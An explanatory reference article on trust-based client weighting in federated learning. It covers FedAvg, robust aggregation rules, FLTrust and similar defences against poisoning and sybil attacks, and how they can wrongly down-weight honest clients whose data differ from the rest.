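# Trust-based client weighting in federated learning and the risk of penalising honest clients

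## What does a federated learning server do with its clients' updates, and why would it distrust some?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a new shared model. In trust-based client weighting, the server scores each client based on the changes it sends and gives clients with low scores less influence on the shared model. This is meant to protect the model from sabotage, but an honest hospital whose patients are unlike other hospitals' can get the same low score as a saboteur.

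McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced and named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, whose photos and typed messages are often too private or too large to upload. Google has since used the method for its Gboard keyboard, Apple for recognising the phrase "Hey Siri", and the Chinese bank WeBank for detecting money laundering. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a large survey, separates cross-device federations, which can reach billions of phones or sensors, from cross-silo federations, which typically have 2 to 100 organisations. The distinction matters for trust because a server that works with twenty hospitals can identify each one and works with it over many rounds, whereas a given phone will probably take part only once.

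### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the server picks the clients that will take part and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client adjusts the parameters using its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and changes each parameter slightly to reduce the error on that batch. The clients return their results, and the server combines them and applies the combination to the global model. Avent and colleagues estimate that a round on phones typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices and that a model needs 500 to 10,000 rounds.

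Each client returns an update, which is the difference between the model it ended with and the model it received. An update has one number for every parameter, so it can be treated as a vector with a direction and a length. One of the image models that McMahan's team trained had 1,663,370 parameters, so each update to it was a vector with that many dimensions.

The standard way to combine updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Write $w_t$ for the global model in round $t$, $\Delta_k$ for the update from client $k$, $n_k$ for the number of training examples that client holds, and $n$ for the total across the clients taking part. The new model is then

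$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

The fraction $n_k/n$ is the client's aggregation weight. McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as an average of the clients' finished models, which is equivalent because all clients start the round from $w_t$.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and clients A, B and C hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. Their aggregation weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If A sends the update (2, 1), B sends (1, 2) and C sends (1, 1), the first parameter moves by 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.1, and the second by 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.3.

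Suppose a fourth client, D, joins with 250 examples and sends (−50, −50). Its weight is 0.2, and the combined update becomes (−9.12, −8.96). Both parameters fall by about nine, even though the clients with four fifths of the data sent updates that would raise them by one or two. If D had sent (−500, −500), both would have fallen by about 99. A much smaller update can also do harm. If D sent (−4.4, −5.2), it would exactly cancel the other three updates and leave the model unchanged.

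Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that whenever the server combines updates with fixed, non-zero weights, a single client that can send anything it likes can make the result any vector. They note that setting that client's weight to zero would undo the harm, but the server would first need a way to detect which client it is. Trust scores are an attempt to identify such clients.

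### What makes an update bad

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send arbitrary messages, and the term covers accident as well as malice.

A deliberate attack can be untargeted, lowering the model's accuracy across the board, or targeted, changing its behaviour on only a few inputs. In an example of a targeted attack from Avent and colleagues, an image classifier labels green cars as birds but gets nearly everything else right. Tracking only overall accuracy would hardly reveal this damage.

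Faults can produce bad updates without anyone intending harm. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication channels. Software that prepares the data can also fail, for instance by inverting the pixels of every image, and users can mislabel data by tapping "not relevant" by mistake. Avent and colleagues judge such failures generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common, so a server looking for attackers may mostly find faulty equipment.

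*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), describes free-riders, clients that save computing power by training on only a small part of their data or sending arbitrary numbers, yet still receive the finished model. Other clients overstate the size of their dataset to collect a larger reward. Under FedAvg, this also gives them more influence over the model, because the server weights each client's update by its reported number of examples.

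### Honest clients with different data

An update can also stand out when nothing is wrong with it. Much of statistical theory assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (IID), which in federated learning would mean that every client's examples look like random draws from one common pool. Clients' data rarely fit this assumption. McMahan's team treated non-IID data as a defining feature of federated learning from the start, because the data on one person's phone don't represent the data of all users. This reference calls non-IID data heterogeneous.

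Two kinds of difference between clients matter most here. With label differences, clients hold the classes in different proportions, but examples of a given class look the same everywhere. Avent and colleagues point out that kangaroos live only in Australia or in zoos, so only some phones will have photos of them. With population differences, the inputs vary because the people or instruments they come from vary. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* (Alhawas and Rassam, 2026) gives the example of hospitals whose datasets differ in patient demographics, medical conditions and data quality. Real federations probably have both kinds, along with others, such as clients that would label the same input differently.

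Researchers seldom have real federated data, so they split a public dataset among simulated clients, using the Dirichlet distribution to make the split uneven. For each client, the simulation draws random class proportions, say 70% cats, 25% dogs and 5% birds, and assigns examples to match. The concentration parameter α controls how uneven these proportions are. As α grows very large, every client gets the same mixture, and as it approaches zero, each client gets a single class.

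Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used this parameter to measure how heterogeneity affects plain FedAvg. They divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 training images each, and tried eight values of α. With five clients per round and one pass over the local data, accuracy fell to around 35% at the skewed end of the range, against 86.0% for a centrally trained baseline, even though every client was honest. The server could recover much of the loss without assessing any client's trustworthiness. When it added momentum, a running memory of past combined updates, accuracy in that setting stayed above 75%.

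The value α = 0.5 is common. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) uses it for medical scans, and *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses it to represent severe heterogeneity. But papers define α differently. The LoRA paper gives each class its own parameter equal to α, while Hsu and colleagues divide α equally among the classes, so with ten classes each gets a tenth of it. At α = 0.5 with ten classes, a class makes up 10% of a client's data on average under both conventions, but the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points under the first and about 24 under Hsu's. Anyone comparing how often two defences mislabel honest clients "at α = 0.5" has to check which formula each used.

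The usual Dirichlet split also makes clients differ only in their mix of labels, so it poorly represents hospitals whose patients differ in age or whose scanners come from different manufacturers. In *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021) recommend such splits for studying how an algorithm responds as heterogeneity rises, but warn against treating them as realistic federated data.

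### Comparing updates, and the older robust rules

To decide that an update is odd, the server needs a measure of how far it lies from something else. Two measures do most of the work. Cosine similarity compares direction only: it divides the dot product of two updates by the product of their lengths,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Euclidean distance, $\lVert u - v\rVert$, is the straight-line gap between the tips of the two arrows, and it responds to length as well as direction. In the example above, A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and lie 1.4 apart, while C and D have a similarity of −1 and lie 72 apart. A client that sent (50, 50) would be a perfect match for C on cosine similarity and 69 away on distance, so a server that checks only one of the two can miss a good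 deal.

Before trust scores, the usual defence was robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule whose result a few bad values cannot change much. Under one such rule, the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter and uses the middle one in the combined update.

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. For each one, the server drops a fixed fraction of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest, then averages the rest. The fraction has to be at least the share of bad clients, or some of their values can remain in the average.

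Krum, which Blanchard's team proposed, scores each update by summing its squared Euclidean distances to the $n - f - 2$ other updates nearest to it, where $n$ is now the number of clients and $f$ is the number of bad clients the server allows for. The server takes the update with the lowest score as the result for that round and discards the rest.

For the four updates in the example, the median is (1, 1), and so is a trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom quarter. Both ignore how many examples each client holds, so A with 100 counts as much as C with 600. Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, so tolerating one bad client takes at least five clients in total, which is restrictive for a small federation. Its successor, MultiKrum, averages several low-scoring updates and usually performs better in practice. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave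 the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

The proofs behind the original three rules rely on an assumption that does not hold in federations. Yin and colleagues assume that every machine draws its data from one distribution, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that the honest machines' gradient estimates all come from one distribution. Blanchard and colleagues even list "biases in the way the data samples are distributed" among the practical causes of Byzantine failure. That is reasonable in a data centre, where the operator can reshuffle the data, but in a federation it puts an honest clinic with unusual patients in the same category as a broken machine.

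### Excluding, capping and weighting

A server can respond to a client it suspects in three ways. It can exclude the client by setting its aggregation weight to zero, either for the round or permanently. Raj P V and colleagues call detecting and excluding adversaries vital to a reliable model. It can cap the client's update, also known as clipping, which shortens an update that exceeds a chosen length to that length and keeps its direction. Or it can lower the client's weight by degrees, which this reference calls soft weighting. Trust-based schemes mostly use soft weighting, based on either a trust score that the server computes anew each round or a reputation that it carries over from earlier rounds.

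The table applies each response to client D, which holds 250 examples and sent (−50, −50).

| Response | What happens to D | Combined update |
|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | weight 0.2, full length | (−9.12, −8.96) |
| Exclusion | weight 0 | (1.10, 1.30) |
| Capping at length 2.5 | weight 0.2, update shrinks to (−1.77, −1.77) | (0.53, 0.69) |
| Soft weighting | D counts as 25 examples, full length | (−0.15, 0.05) |

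Excluding D works best here because D really is bad. Soft weighting does surprisingly badly because D's update is so long that it cancels a round of progress even at a tenth of its normal influence. A scheme that only lowers weights therefore also needs a cap on update length.

The ranking changes if D is an honest clinic that sent (−2, 1). The cap leaves that update alone because its length is only 2.2, so the model learns from the clinic's patients as it would under FedAvg. Exclusion discards the update, and soft weighting at a tenth nearly does. However, the cap also leaves a saboteur's update alone if it is of ordinary length.

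So the choice depends on which sort of client D is, and the server has little evidence to tell. A company that trains a model centrally can check the records behind a strange result for inverted images or wrong labels. A federated server cannot, because federated learning is designed to keep those records from it. Some federations also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot score them individually.

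Wang and colleagues write that even when the server can see every update, it is hard to tell a client with unique data from a clever attacker. For example, a hospital with mislabelled scans and a children's hospital in a federation that otherwise treats adults may each send an update that points away from all the others. The server can measure the lengths and angles of both updates, but the scans that would explain them stay in the hospitals.

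## How does a server score updates against data it trusts?

A server that cannot inspect its clients' records can still collect a few records of its own, train on them, and compare every client's update with the result. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) introduced this way of weighting clients in *FLTrust*. They argue that the older robust rules fail against well-designed attacks because any client might be malicious, so comparing clients with one another gives the server no trusted reference. FLTrust gets its reference from a root dataset, a small clean dataset that the server's operator collects and labels, which holds only 100 examples in most of the experiments.

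### The FLTrust rule

Each round begins as it does under FedAvg, and the clients return their updates $\Delta_k$. Meanwhile, the server trains a copy of the global model $w_t$ on the root dataset, using the same procedure as the clients, which gives it an update of its own, $\Delta_0$. It then computes a trust score for each client:

$$s_k = \max\left(0,\ \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\right).$$

A client's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and the one the server computes from its trusted data, with negative values replaced by zero. A client whose update is perpendicular to the server's, or points away from it, therefore has no influence in that round.

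Next, the server rescales every client's update to the length of its own:

$$\tilde{\Delta}_k = \frac{\lVert \Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k .$$

A very long update therefore cannot swamp the others. Unlike a cap, this step also stretches short updates, because Cao's team reason that short updates more often come from honest clients. The server finally averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score, and applies the average with a step size $\eta$:

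$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_k s_k\,\tilde{\Delta}_k}{\sum_k s_k}.$$

These formulas don't include the number of examples a client holds. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, point out that a client's influence depends only on the direction of its update, so a hospital with 100 scans counts as much as one with 10,000 if their updates make the same angle with the server's. This removes the incentive to overstate dataset size but also discards information that FedAvg uses.

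Cao and colleagues tested each step's contribution using MNIST images of handwritten digits, divided unevenly among the clients. Training on the 100 root examples alone gave an error of 21%, against 5% for FLTrust, so the clients' data improved the model. Without rescaling, an attack that multiplies the length of malicious updates raised the error to 94%. Including the server's own update in the average with a score of 1 raised the error to 7% without an attack and to 94% under an attack designed against FLTrust.

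Removing FLTrust's clipping at zero raised the error from 5% to 28%, even with no attacker present. The clipped and unclipped rules differ only when a client's cosine is negative, so some honest clients must have sent updates that pointed away from the server's. Standard FLTrust discarded those updates, while the unclipped rule applied them in reverse. Cao's team credit FLTrust's accuracy to its use of all the clients' updates, but this experiment implies that it excluded some honest ones even on an easy task.

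### The same clients under two references

The table gives FLTrust's scores for four hypothetical clients with two-parameter updates. A, B and C are honest and have different data, and D is an attacker that sends a large update. Each client is scored against two possible server updates, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which two different root datasets might produce.

| Client | Update | Cosine with (1, 0) | Weight | Cosine with (0.6, 0.8) | Weight |
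|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 53% | 0.96 | 53% |
| B | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.60 | 40% | −0.28 | 0 |
| C | (0.1, 0.995) | 0.10 | 7% | 0.86 | 47% |
| D | (−10, 0) | −1.00 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 |

When its own update is (1, 0), the server divides the trust scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 by their sum, 1.5, to get the weights. The combined update is then (0.67, 0.07). If the server's update is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the combined update is (0.47, 0.79). Both are reasonable steps, but a plain average of the four client updates would be (−2.13, 0.20), which moves the first parameter the wrong way.

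FLTrust stops the attacker under either reference. But changing the reference cuts B's share of the combined update from 40% to zero and raises C's from 7% to 47%, although neither client changed anything. The choice of root data determined which honest client the server distrusted. The scores in the last column don't separate B from D, since both have negative cosines and get zero.

### What the original experiments found

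Cao's team tested FLTrust on six datasets, with 100 clients on four of them and 30 or 40 on the others. They made 20% of the clients malicious. To make the data heterogeneous, they divided the clients into one group per class and sent each training example to the group for its class with probability 0.5. About half of each client's examples therefore came from one class.

The FLTrust experiments used five attacks. In label flipping, malicious clients train on wrong labels. In the Krum and Trim attacks, malicious clients know every honest update and craft their own to push the model backwards despite defences such as Krum (for the Krum attack) or the trimmed mean and median (for the Trim attack). In the scaling attack, malicious clients plant a backdoor, so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular pattern, and multiply their updates to strengthen it. The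 adaptive attack uses the same approach as the Krum and Trim attacks but targets FLTrust's own formula.

On CIFAR-10, FLTrust had an error rate of 18% without an attack and at most 20% under any of the five attacks. FedAvg did slightly better without an attack, at 16%, but its error rate reached 81% under the Trim attack and 90% under the adaptive attack, which is no better than random guessing among ten classes. The older robust rules had higher error rates even without an attack, at 25% for the median and 54% for Krum.

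FLTrust also does not need most clients to be honest, because it compares each update with the server's own update rather than with those of other clients. Under the adaptive attack, its error stayed close to that of FedAvg without an attack when up to 40% of clients were malicious on every dataset, and up to 60% on some.

The setup of these experiments favoured honest clients in one respect. Every class had its own group of clients, usually ten, so no client was alone in being unusual. In a federation with one children's hospital among adult hospitals, the children's hospital would have no similar clients.

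Cao and colleagues also prove that FLTrust's model stays within a bounded distance of the best possible model, however many clients are malicious. The bound tightens as the root dataset grows and loosens as the model gains parameters. The proof assumes that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover federations with heterogeneous data. It also assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which is not true of neural networks.

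### A root dataset skewed towards one class

In the main experiments, the researchers drew the root dataset at random from the clients' pooled data, which a real server never sees. They therefore also tested root datasets that took a fixed share of their 100 examples from one class. The table gives the error on CIFAR-10 in per cent. A share of 0.1 means the root dataset is balanced.

| Attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
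|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 | 18 | 21 | 90 | 90 |
| Label flipping | 18 | 19 | 20 | 24 | 90 | 90 |
| Krum attack | 18 | 18 | 19 | 33 | 90 | 90 |
| Trim attack | 20 | 20 | 24 | 63 | 90 | 90 |
| Adaptive attack | 20 | 20 | 27 | 68 | 90 | 90 |

FLTrust tolerates a fair amount of skew in the root data, which is encouraging for an operator who gets the class proportions roughly right. Without an attack, the error barely moves as one class's share of the root images rises to 0.6. At 0.8, where 80 images show one class and the other nine classes share 20, the error jumps to the level of guessing, so the defence alone ruins the model.

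The protection against attacks fails earlier, though, so a root dataset can be too skewed to defend the model even when it works well enough in ordinary use. At a share of 0.6, the error is 21% without an attack, which would give an operator little reason to worry, but 68% under the adaptive attack.

When 80% of the root examples came from one class and there was no attack, FLTrust collapsed on only one of the six datasets, CIFAR-10. On images of colorectal cancer tissue, its error was 13% under those conditions, against 10% with a balanced root dataset. When all the root examples came from one class, FLTrust failed badly on every dataset, with errors between 34% and 90%.

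The test has two gaps that matter for honest clients. It measures the finished model's error over all test examples, so it does not show which clients lost influence as the skew grew. It also varies only the mix of classes, so a root dataset of adult scans with the right proportion of each diagnosis would count as unskewed even if the federation included a children's hospital.

### Scoring an update by its effect on the loss

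Instead of measuring an update's direction, a server can try the update out. It adds the update to the current model, runs the result on its own data and checks whether the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, goes down. This is validation scoring. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, developed an early version for clusters of machines that share a training job. Written for the updates used here, their score is

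$$\text{score}(\Delta_k) = f(w_t) - f(w_t + \Delta_k) - \rho\,\lVert \Delta_k\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the loss on a small batch of the server's data and $\rho$ is a small constant. The score rewards an update for reducing the loss and penalises it for being long, since a long bad update does more harm than a short one. The server ranks the updates by score, discards a fixed number $b$ from the bottom, and averages the rest. It picks the batch only after the updates arrive, so an attacker cannot tailor an update to those examples. In their experiments with 20 machines, a batch of four images was enough. The method needs only one honest machine, provided that $b$ is at least the number of bad ones.

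Validation scoring depends on the reference data much as FLTrust does. For a small update, the fall in loss is approximately the dot product of the update with the direction that reduces the server's loss fastest, so it has the same sign as their cosine similarity. Suppose the four clients above send updates to a model at (0, 0), and the server's loss is half the squared distance to the point that best suits its data. If that point is (1, 0), A's update lowers the loss by 0.3 and B's lowers it by 0.1, while C's raises it by 0.4 and D's raises it by 60. If the point is (0.6, 0.8), A's update lowers the loss by 0.46 and C's lowers it by 0.36, while B's raises it by 0.78. A server that discards the two updates with the lowest scores keeps A and B in the first case and A and C in the second.

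Xie and colleagues rank updates instead of setting a threshold because, they say, suspecting machines is likely to produce false positives. With ranking, the server discards $b$ updates even when no machine misbehaves. In a test with no faults, it dropped four of 20 honest updates in every round, and training still converged as fast as with plain averaging. Losing those four did almost no harm because all 20 machines drew their data from one distribution, so the remaining 16 could stand in for them.

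A clinic with unusual patients has no such stand-in. Xie's team extend their proof to machines with different data, but they assume the server holds the entire dataset, as when a coordinator hands out portions of its own data to volunteers' computers. Their bound for this case also contains an error term that further training does not remove, of order $b/m$, the share of updates the server discards.

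Later methods also use trusted data but don't fix $b$ in advance. *FedGreed* (2025) adds client updates one at a time according to their loss on the server's dataset, without needing to know how many clients are malicious. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) also ranks updates by their loss on server data and uses only those with the lowest loss, assuming that at least one client per round is honest.

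These methods can still penalise honest clients whose data differ from other clients' data. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) describes a scheme that judges each client's validation result against the others in the same round, so a client can pass without improving the loss. This is more lenient than a fixed threshold, but the scheme still kept fewer honest clients when the Dirichlet parameter fell from α = 0.5 to α = 0.1, which made their data more uneven. The acceptance rates are totals over all honest clients, so they don't show whether the rejected clients had the most skewed or the smallest datasets.

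### FLTG changes the weights but keeps the filter

FLTrust uses the server's update to exclude clients and to weight those that remain, so a poor root dataset distorts both steps. *FLTG* (Wen, Ai et al., 2025) keeps the exclusion step but bases the weights on something other than the server's update.

Their server first drops every client whose cosine with the server's update is not positive. Among the clients that remain, it finds the one whose update is least similar to the previous round's combined update, and makes that client the reference. Each remaining client then gets the score

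$$s_k = 1 - \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_{\text{ref}}),$$

so clients that resemble the reference get less weight, and clients that differ from it get more. Rescaling and averaging follow as in FLTrust. Wen's team reason that a malicious update which slips through the filter will probably be the odd one out, and that its allies will resemble it.

In the example, suppose the server's update and the previous combined update both point along (1, 0). A, B and C pass the filter, and C becomes the reference because its cosine with the previous combined update is only 0.1. The weights are 16% for A, 84% for B and 0 for C. If both updates instead point along (0.6, 0.8), only A and C pass, C is again the reference, and A gets 100% of the weight.

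After the first round, the reference client always gets zero, because its cosine with itself is 1. This is desirable if the client is an attacker. But an honest clinic whose patients differ from everyone else's could easily be the least similar client, so FLTG can exclude the client it is meant to treat more fairly. Clients with similar patients would also lose weight.

FLTG tolerated skewed root data better than FLTrust in tests by Wen and colleagues. On MNIST, with all root examples from one class and no attack, FLTG reached 92% accuracy and FLTrust 35%. With 80% of root examples from one class and the adaptive attack, FLTG reached 94% and FLTrust 10%. Both methods failed under every attack tried when all root examples came from one class. All these runs used clients with IID data, so they test the effect of skewed root data, not of unusual honest clients. Wen and colleagues also found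 FLTG ahead of FLTrust on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous clients and a stronger attack, but they measured only the accuracy of the shared model. In their main comparison, they re-ran only FLTrust and rescaled the published figures for FedAvg, Krum and the other older rules, so it adds no new evidence about those rules.

### Re-tests of FLTrust

Wen's re-run of FLTrust on MNIST with IID clients did not reproduce the original breakdown points. At a share of 0.8 under the Krum attack, Wen's re-run reached 94% accuracy, where Cao's team had recorded 11%. At a share of 0.6 under the adaptive attack, it reached 10%, where Cao's team had recorded 88%. Operators therefore can't rely on the thresholds in the skew table as safe limits.

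Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, did not reproduce FLTrust's CIFAR-10 result, although they built on the official code and kept the same number of clients, share of attackers and root dataset size. Without an attack, their FLTrust reached only 53% accuracy, compared with 82% in the original (an error of 18%). Accuracy fell to 32% under the Krum attack and 33% under the Trim attack. They suspect that the original model had an undisclosed starting point or that the images went through an extra processing step. Their results on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, came close to the originals, so the problem seems to lie with the harder task.

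Results from other tests vary widely. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) reports 73% accuracy for FLTrust on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous clients, 20% of them malicious, and privacy noise added during training. In many of the *ATR-Bench* (2025) tests with malicious clients, FLTrust's accuracy on MNIST stayed at 11.35%. That is exactly the share of 1s among MNIST's test images, so the models were probably giving the same answer for every image. The tests used different models, attacks and training settings, so it is hard to say which figure is typical, but the original figures seem to be at the favourable end of the range.

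FLTrust did well when Perifanis and Pavlidis tested it under conditions that suited it. They started from a model that already recognised ten kinds of sketch with 97.5% accuracy and trained only its last layer on ten clients with heterogeneous data. Their root dataset was 1,000 sketches left over from the earlier central training. Without an attack, FLTrust matched FedAvg to within a tenth of a percentage point. When half the clients planted a backdoor, it worked 4% of the time under FLTrust and 31% under FedAvg.

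The scores in that test are informative because no client ever got zero. Honest clients averaged between 0.38 and 0.43, and malicious ones between 0.16 and 0.29. Honest updates were far from parallel to the server's even in an easy setting, and the gap between honest and malicious scores was modest. These are averages over clients, so an individual honest client may have scored as low as an attacker. With half the clients malicious, the attackers' share of the combined update in the backdoor test fell from 50% to 27%, and Perifanis and Pavlidis credit part of the protection to the rescaling.

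Rassou and Gonzalez also ran tests on photographs from automatic cameras in three African wildlife areas: semi-desert, savanna and grassland. Plain FedAvg did best with no attack, under label flipping and under the Trim attack, which cut FLTrust's accuracy from 64% to 43%. The trust scores did more harm than the attacks in this test, which is the closest to a real federation because its clients differ in place and equipment as well as in labels. However, training lasted only 200 rounds.

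### Who chooses the root data?

A company that runs a service can easily get trusted data. Cao and colleagues note that Google asked its employees to type on Gboard to create such data, and that a firm can pay people to label a hundred digits. A provider that trained a model centrally before federating it, as in the sketch experiment, can keep some of its old training data.

A federation of hospitals has no equivalent. The coordinating server may belong to a university or a software firm with no patients, so someone else has to supply the root data. The choice of supplier can shift weight from one member to another, as it did between B and C.

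If one hospital donated its records as the server's root dataset, its own updates would tend to resemble the server's, and it would score well for that reason alone. If it had also labelled some scans wrongly, the server would score every client against those errors, and Cao's team acknowledge that FLTrust may fail when the root data are poisoned. The donor may also have no patients with certain conditions. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) studied skin lesion images from six centres, and several centres had no examples of some rare types. Training on a root dataset without a given lesion type pushes the model away from predicting it, so a centre that treats such lesions would send updates that point partly against the server's.

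Pooling records from all members avoids relying on a single donor, but the members must decide how much each contributes. In Malkani's federation, the largest centre holds 53.4% of the training images and the smallest holds 1.9%. A root dataset of 100 images drawn at random from the pool would contain about 53 from the largest centre and two from the smallest. Equal shares would give each centre about 17, so the smallest centre's share of the root dataset would be nearly nine times its share of the training data. Either rule is defensible, and the members would have to agree on one before seeing how it affects the scores. Malkani did not test any rule that uses server-held data, so the effect on real hospitals is unknown. Pooling also requires each hospital to release some patient records, which federated learning is meant to avoid, though releasing a few dozen with consent may be acceptable.

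A third party could instead hold the root dataset and check updates for the server, as in FL-Auditor, an earlier design described in *FL-OA* (2026). *FL-OA* notes, however, that in practice such data still differ from the clients'. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, the participants score one another on a public benchmark. This removes the need for a private root dataset, but whoever compiled the benchmark chose which patients or pictures to include.

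Rassou and Gonzalez instead give each group of similar clients its own root dataset. Each group applies FLTrust internally, and the server averages the groups' results without scoring them. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under the Trim attack from 33% to 52% but lowered it under label flipping from 53% to 50%. Someone must know which clients belong together, and the method needs more root data. On MNIST without an attack, accuracy was 96% when each of ten groups had 100 root examples, but 79% when the groups shared 100 between them. Each group also needs several clients. If six hospitals all differed from one another, each would form its own group, and the root data used to check its updates would have to represent that hospital's own patients.

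## How does a server score clients by comparing them with one another?

The members of a federation may not agree on a reference dataset, and even a balanced one can lead a server to reject honest clients. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, scored updates by their effect on a balanced set of 10,000 MNIST images. Five clients were attackers, and ten were honest clients that each held images of a single digit. All five attackers got negative scores, which would mean rejection, but so did nine of the ten honest clients.

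Many methods use no reference data and instead compare the clients' updates with one another. Their designers must assume something about how honest and malicious updates differ, and the two common assumptions conflict. One is that honest clients send similar updates, so an update far from the majority is suspicious. The other is that attackers working together send updates that are more alike than honest clients' updates, so near-duplicates are suspicious.

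### Suspecting clients far from the majority

The median and Krum already favour the majority, but they discard much of what clients send. *Attack-Resistant Federated Learning with Residual-based Reweighting* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) averages the clients' models, with weights based on each model's distance from the majority.

Their method starts with single parameters. For each one, the server sorts the $K$ clients' values and plots them against their rank. It then fits a straight line by repeated median regression, which takes medians of the slopes between pairs of points so that a few extreme values barely tilt the line. A client's residual $r$ is the vertical gap between its value and the line. Apart from a small correction for rank, the server's confidence in that value is

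$$c = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\lambda\sqrt{2/K}}{|e|}\right), \qquad e = \frac{r}{1.48\,m\,\left(1 + \frac{5}{K-1}\right)},$$

where $m$ is the median size of the residuals for that parameter and $\lambda$ is a setting, typically 2. If the confidence is below a threshold $\delta$, the server sets it to zero and replaces the client's value with the one on the line.

A client's weight is the sum of its confidences over all parameters, each multiplied by the standard deviation of the clients' confidences for that parameter. Fu's team added this factor because an attacker could otherwise train honestly, alter only 10% of its parameters, and keep about 90% of its confidence. The factor gives most importance to the parameters on which the clients' confidences differ most.

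This design penalises honest clients that move some parameters in a different direction from the other clients. The only clinic that treats a rare condition would probably differ most in the parameters that help recognise it, and the factor emphasises those parameters. If the differences are large enough, the server also overwrites the clinic's values, so the model loses information that no other client could supply.

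The threshold $\delta$ determines how much difference the server tolerates. With 100 clients and $\lambda = 2$, the formulas imply that the server overwrites a value if its residual is more than 44 times the median at $\delta = 0.01$, or more than 2.2 times the median at $\delta = 0.2$. When Fu and colleagues tested both thresholds on MNIST with no attackers and clients that each held two digits, accuracy was 95% at $\delta = 0.01$ and 86% at $\delta = 0.2$. They warn that a larger $\delta$ may eliminate honest models when data are heterogeneous.

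Residual-based reweighting stopped attacks that defeated simpler rules. When one of ten clients planted a backdoor on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 10% of the time after 100 rounds under residual-based reweighting, 73% under the median and almost always under FedAvg.

A server can also leave an unusual client's weight unchanged and have the client adjust its update instead. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), each client turns its update towards a running average of past combined updates, and turns it further the more the two differ. With the control parameter at 0.5, an update whose cosine with the running average is 0.2 becomes a mixture of 60% its own direction and 40% the average's, which raises the cosine to 0.66. An unusual clinic keeps its full weight, but its update reflects less of what makes the clinic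 unusual. A malicious client can skip this step, so the attack-resistant version relies on a root dataset.

### Suspecting clients that are too alike

A majority rule protects the model only while honest clients form the majority. Fung's team studied sybils, which are multiple accounts controlled by one adversary. They trained an MNIST model with ten honest clients, one for each digit, and added two sybils that labelled 1s as 7s. The trained model classified 96% of 1s as 7s, because two clients taught the wrong label for 1s and only one taught the right one. In a later version of the work, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020) point out that enough sybils can shift any summary statistic until honest updates look anomalous.

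FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble each other. The server sums each client's updates over the rounds into a history $H_i$ and computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between every pair of histories. The comparison uses only the model's output layer and gives more importance to the parameters that most affect predictions. Let $v_i$ be client $i$'s highest similarity to any other client.

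Next comes a step that Fung and colleagues call pardoning. An honest client may happen to resemble a sybil, but the sybil will probably resemble its fellow sybils even more. So when $v_j$ is larger than $v_i$, the server multiplies $s_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$, which lowers the similarity that counts against client $i$. It then computes

$$a_i = 1 - \max_j s_{ij}, \qquad \hat a_i = \frac{a_i}{\max_j a_j}, \qquad \text{weight}_i = \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\hat a_i}{1-\hat a_i} + 0.5\right),$$

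and cuts the weight off at 0 and 1. The setting $\kappa$ controls how sharply the rule separates clients. At $\kappa = 1$, which Fung's team used, a client gets zero weight if $\hat a_i$ is below about 0.38 and full weight if it is above about 0.62. The server multiplies each update by its weight and adds the results to the model.

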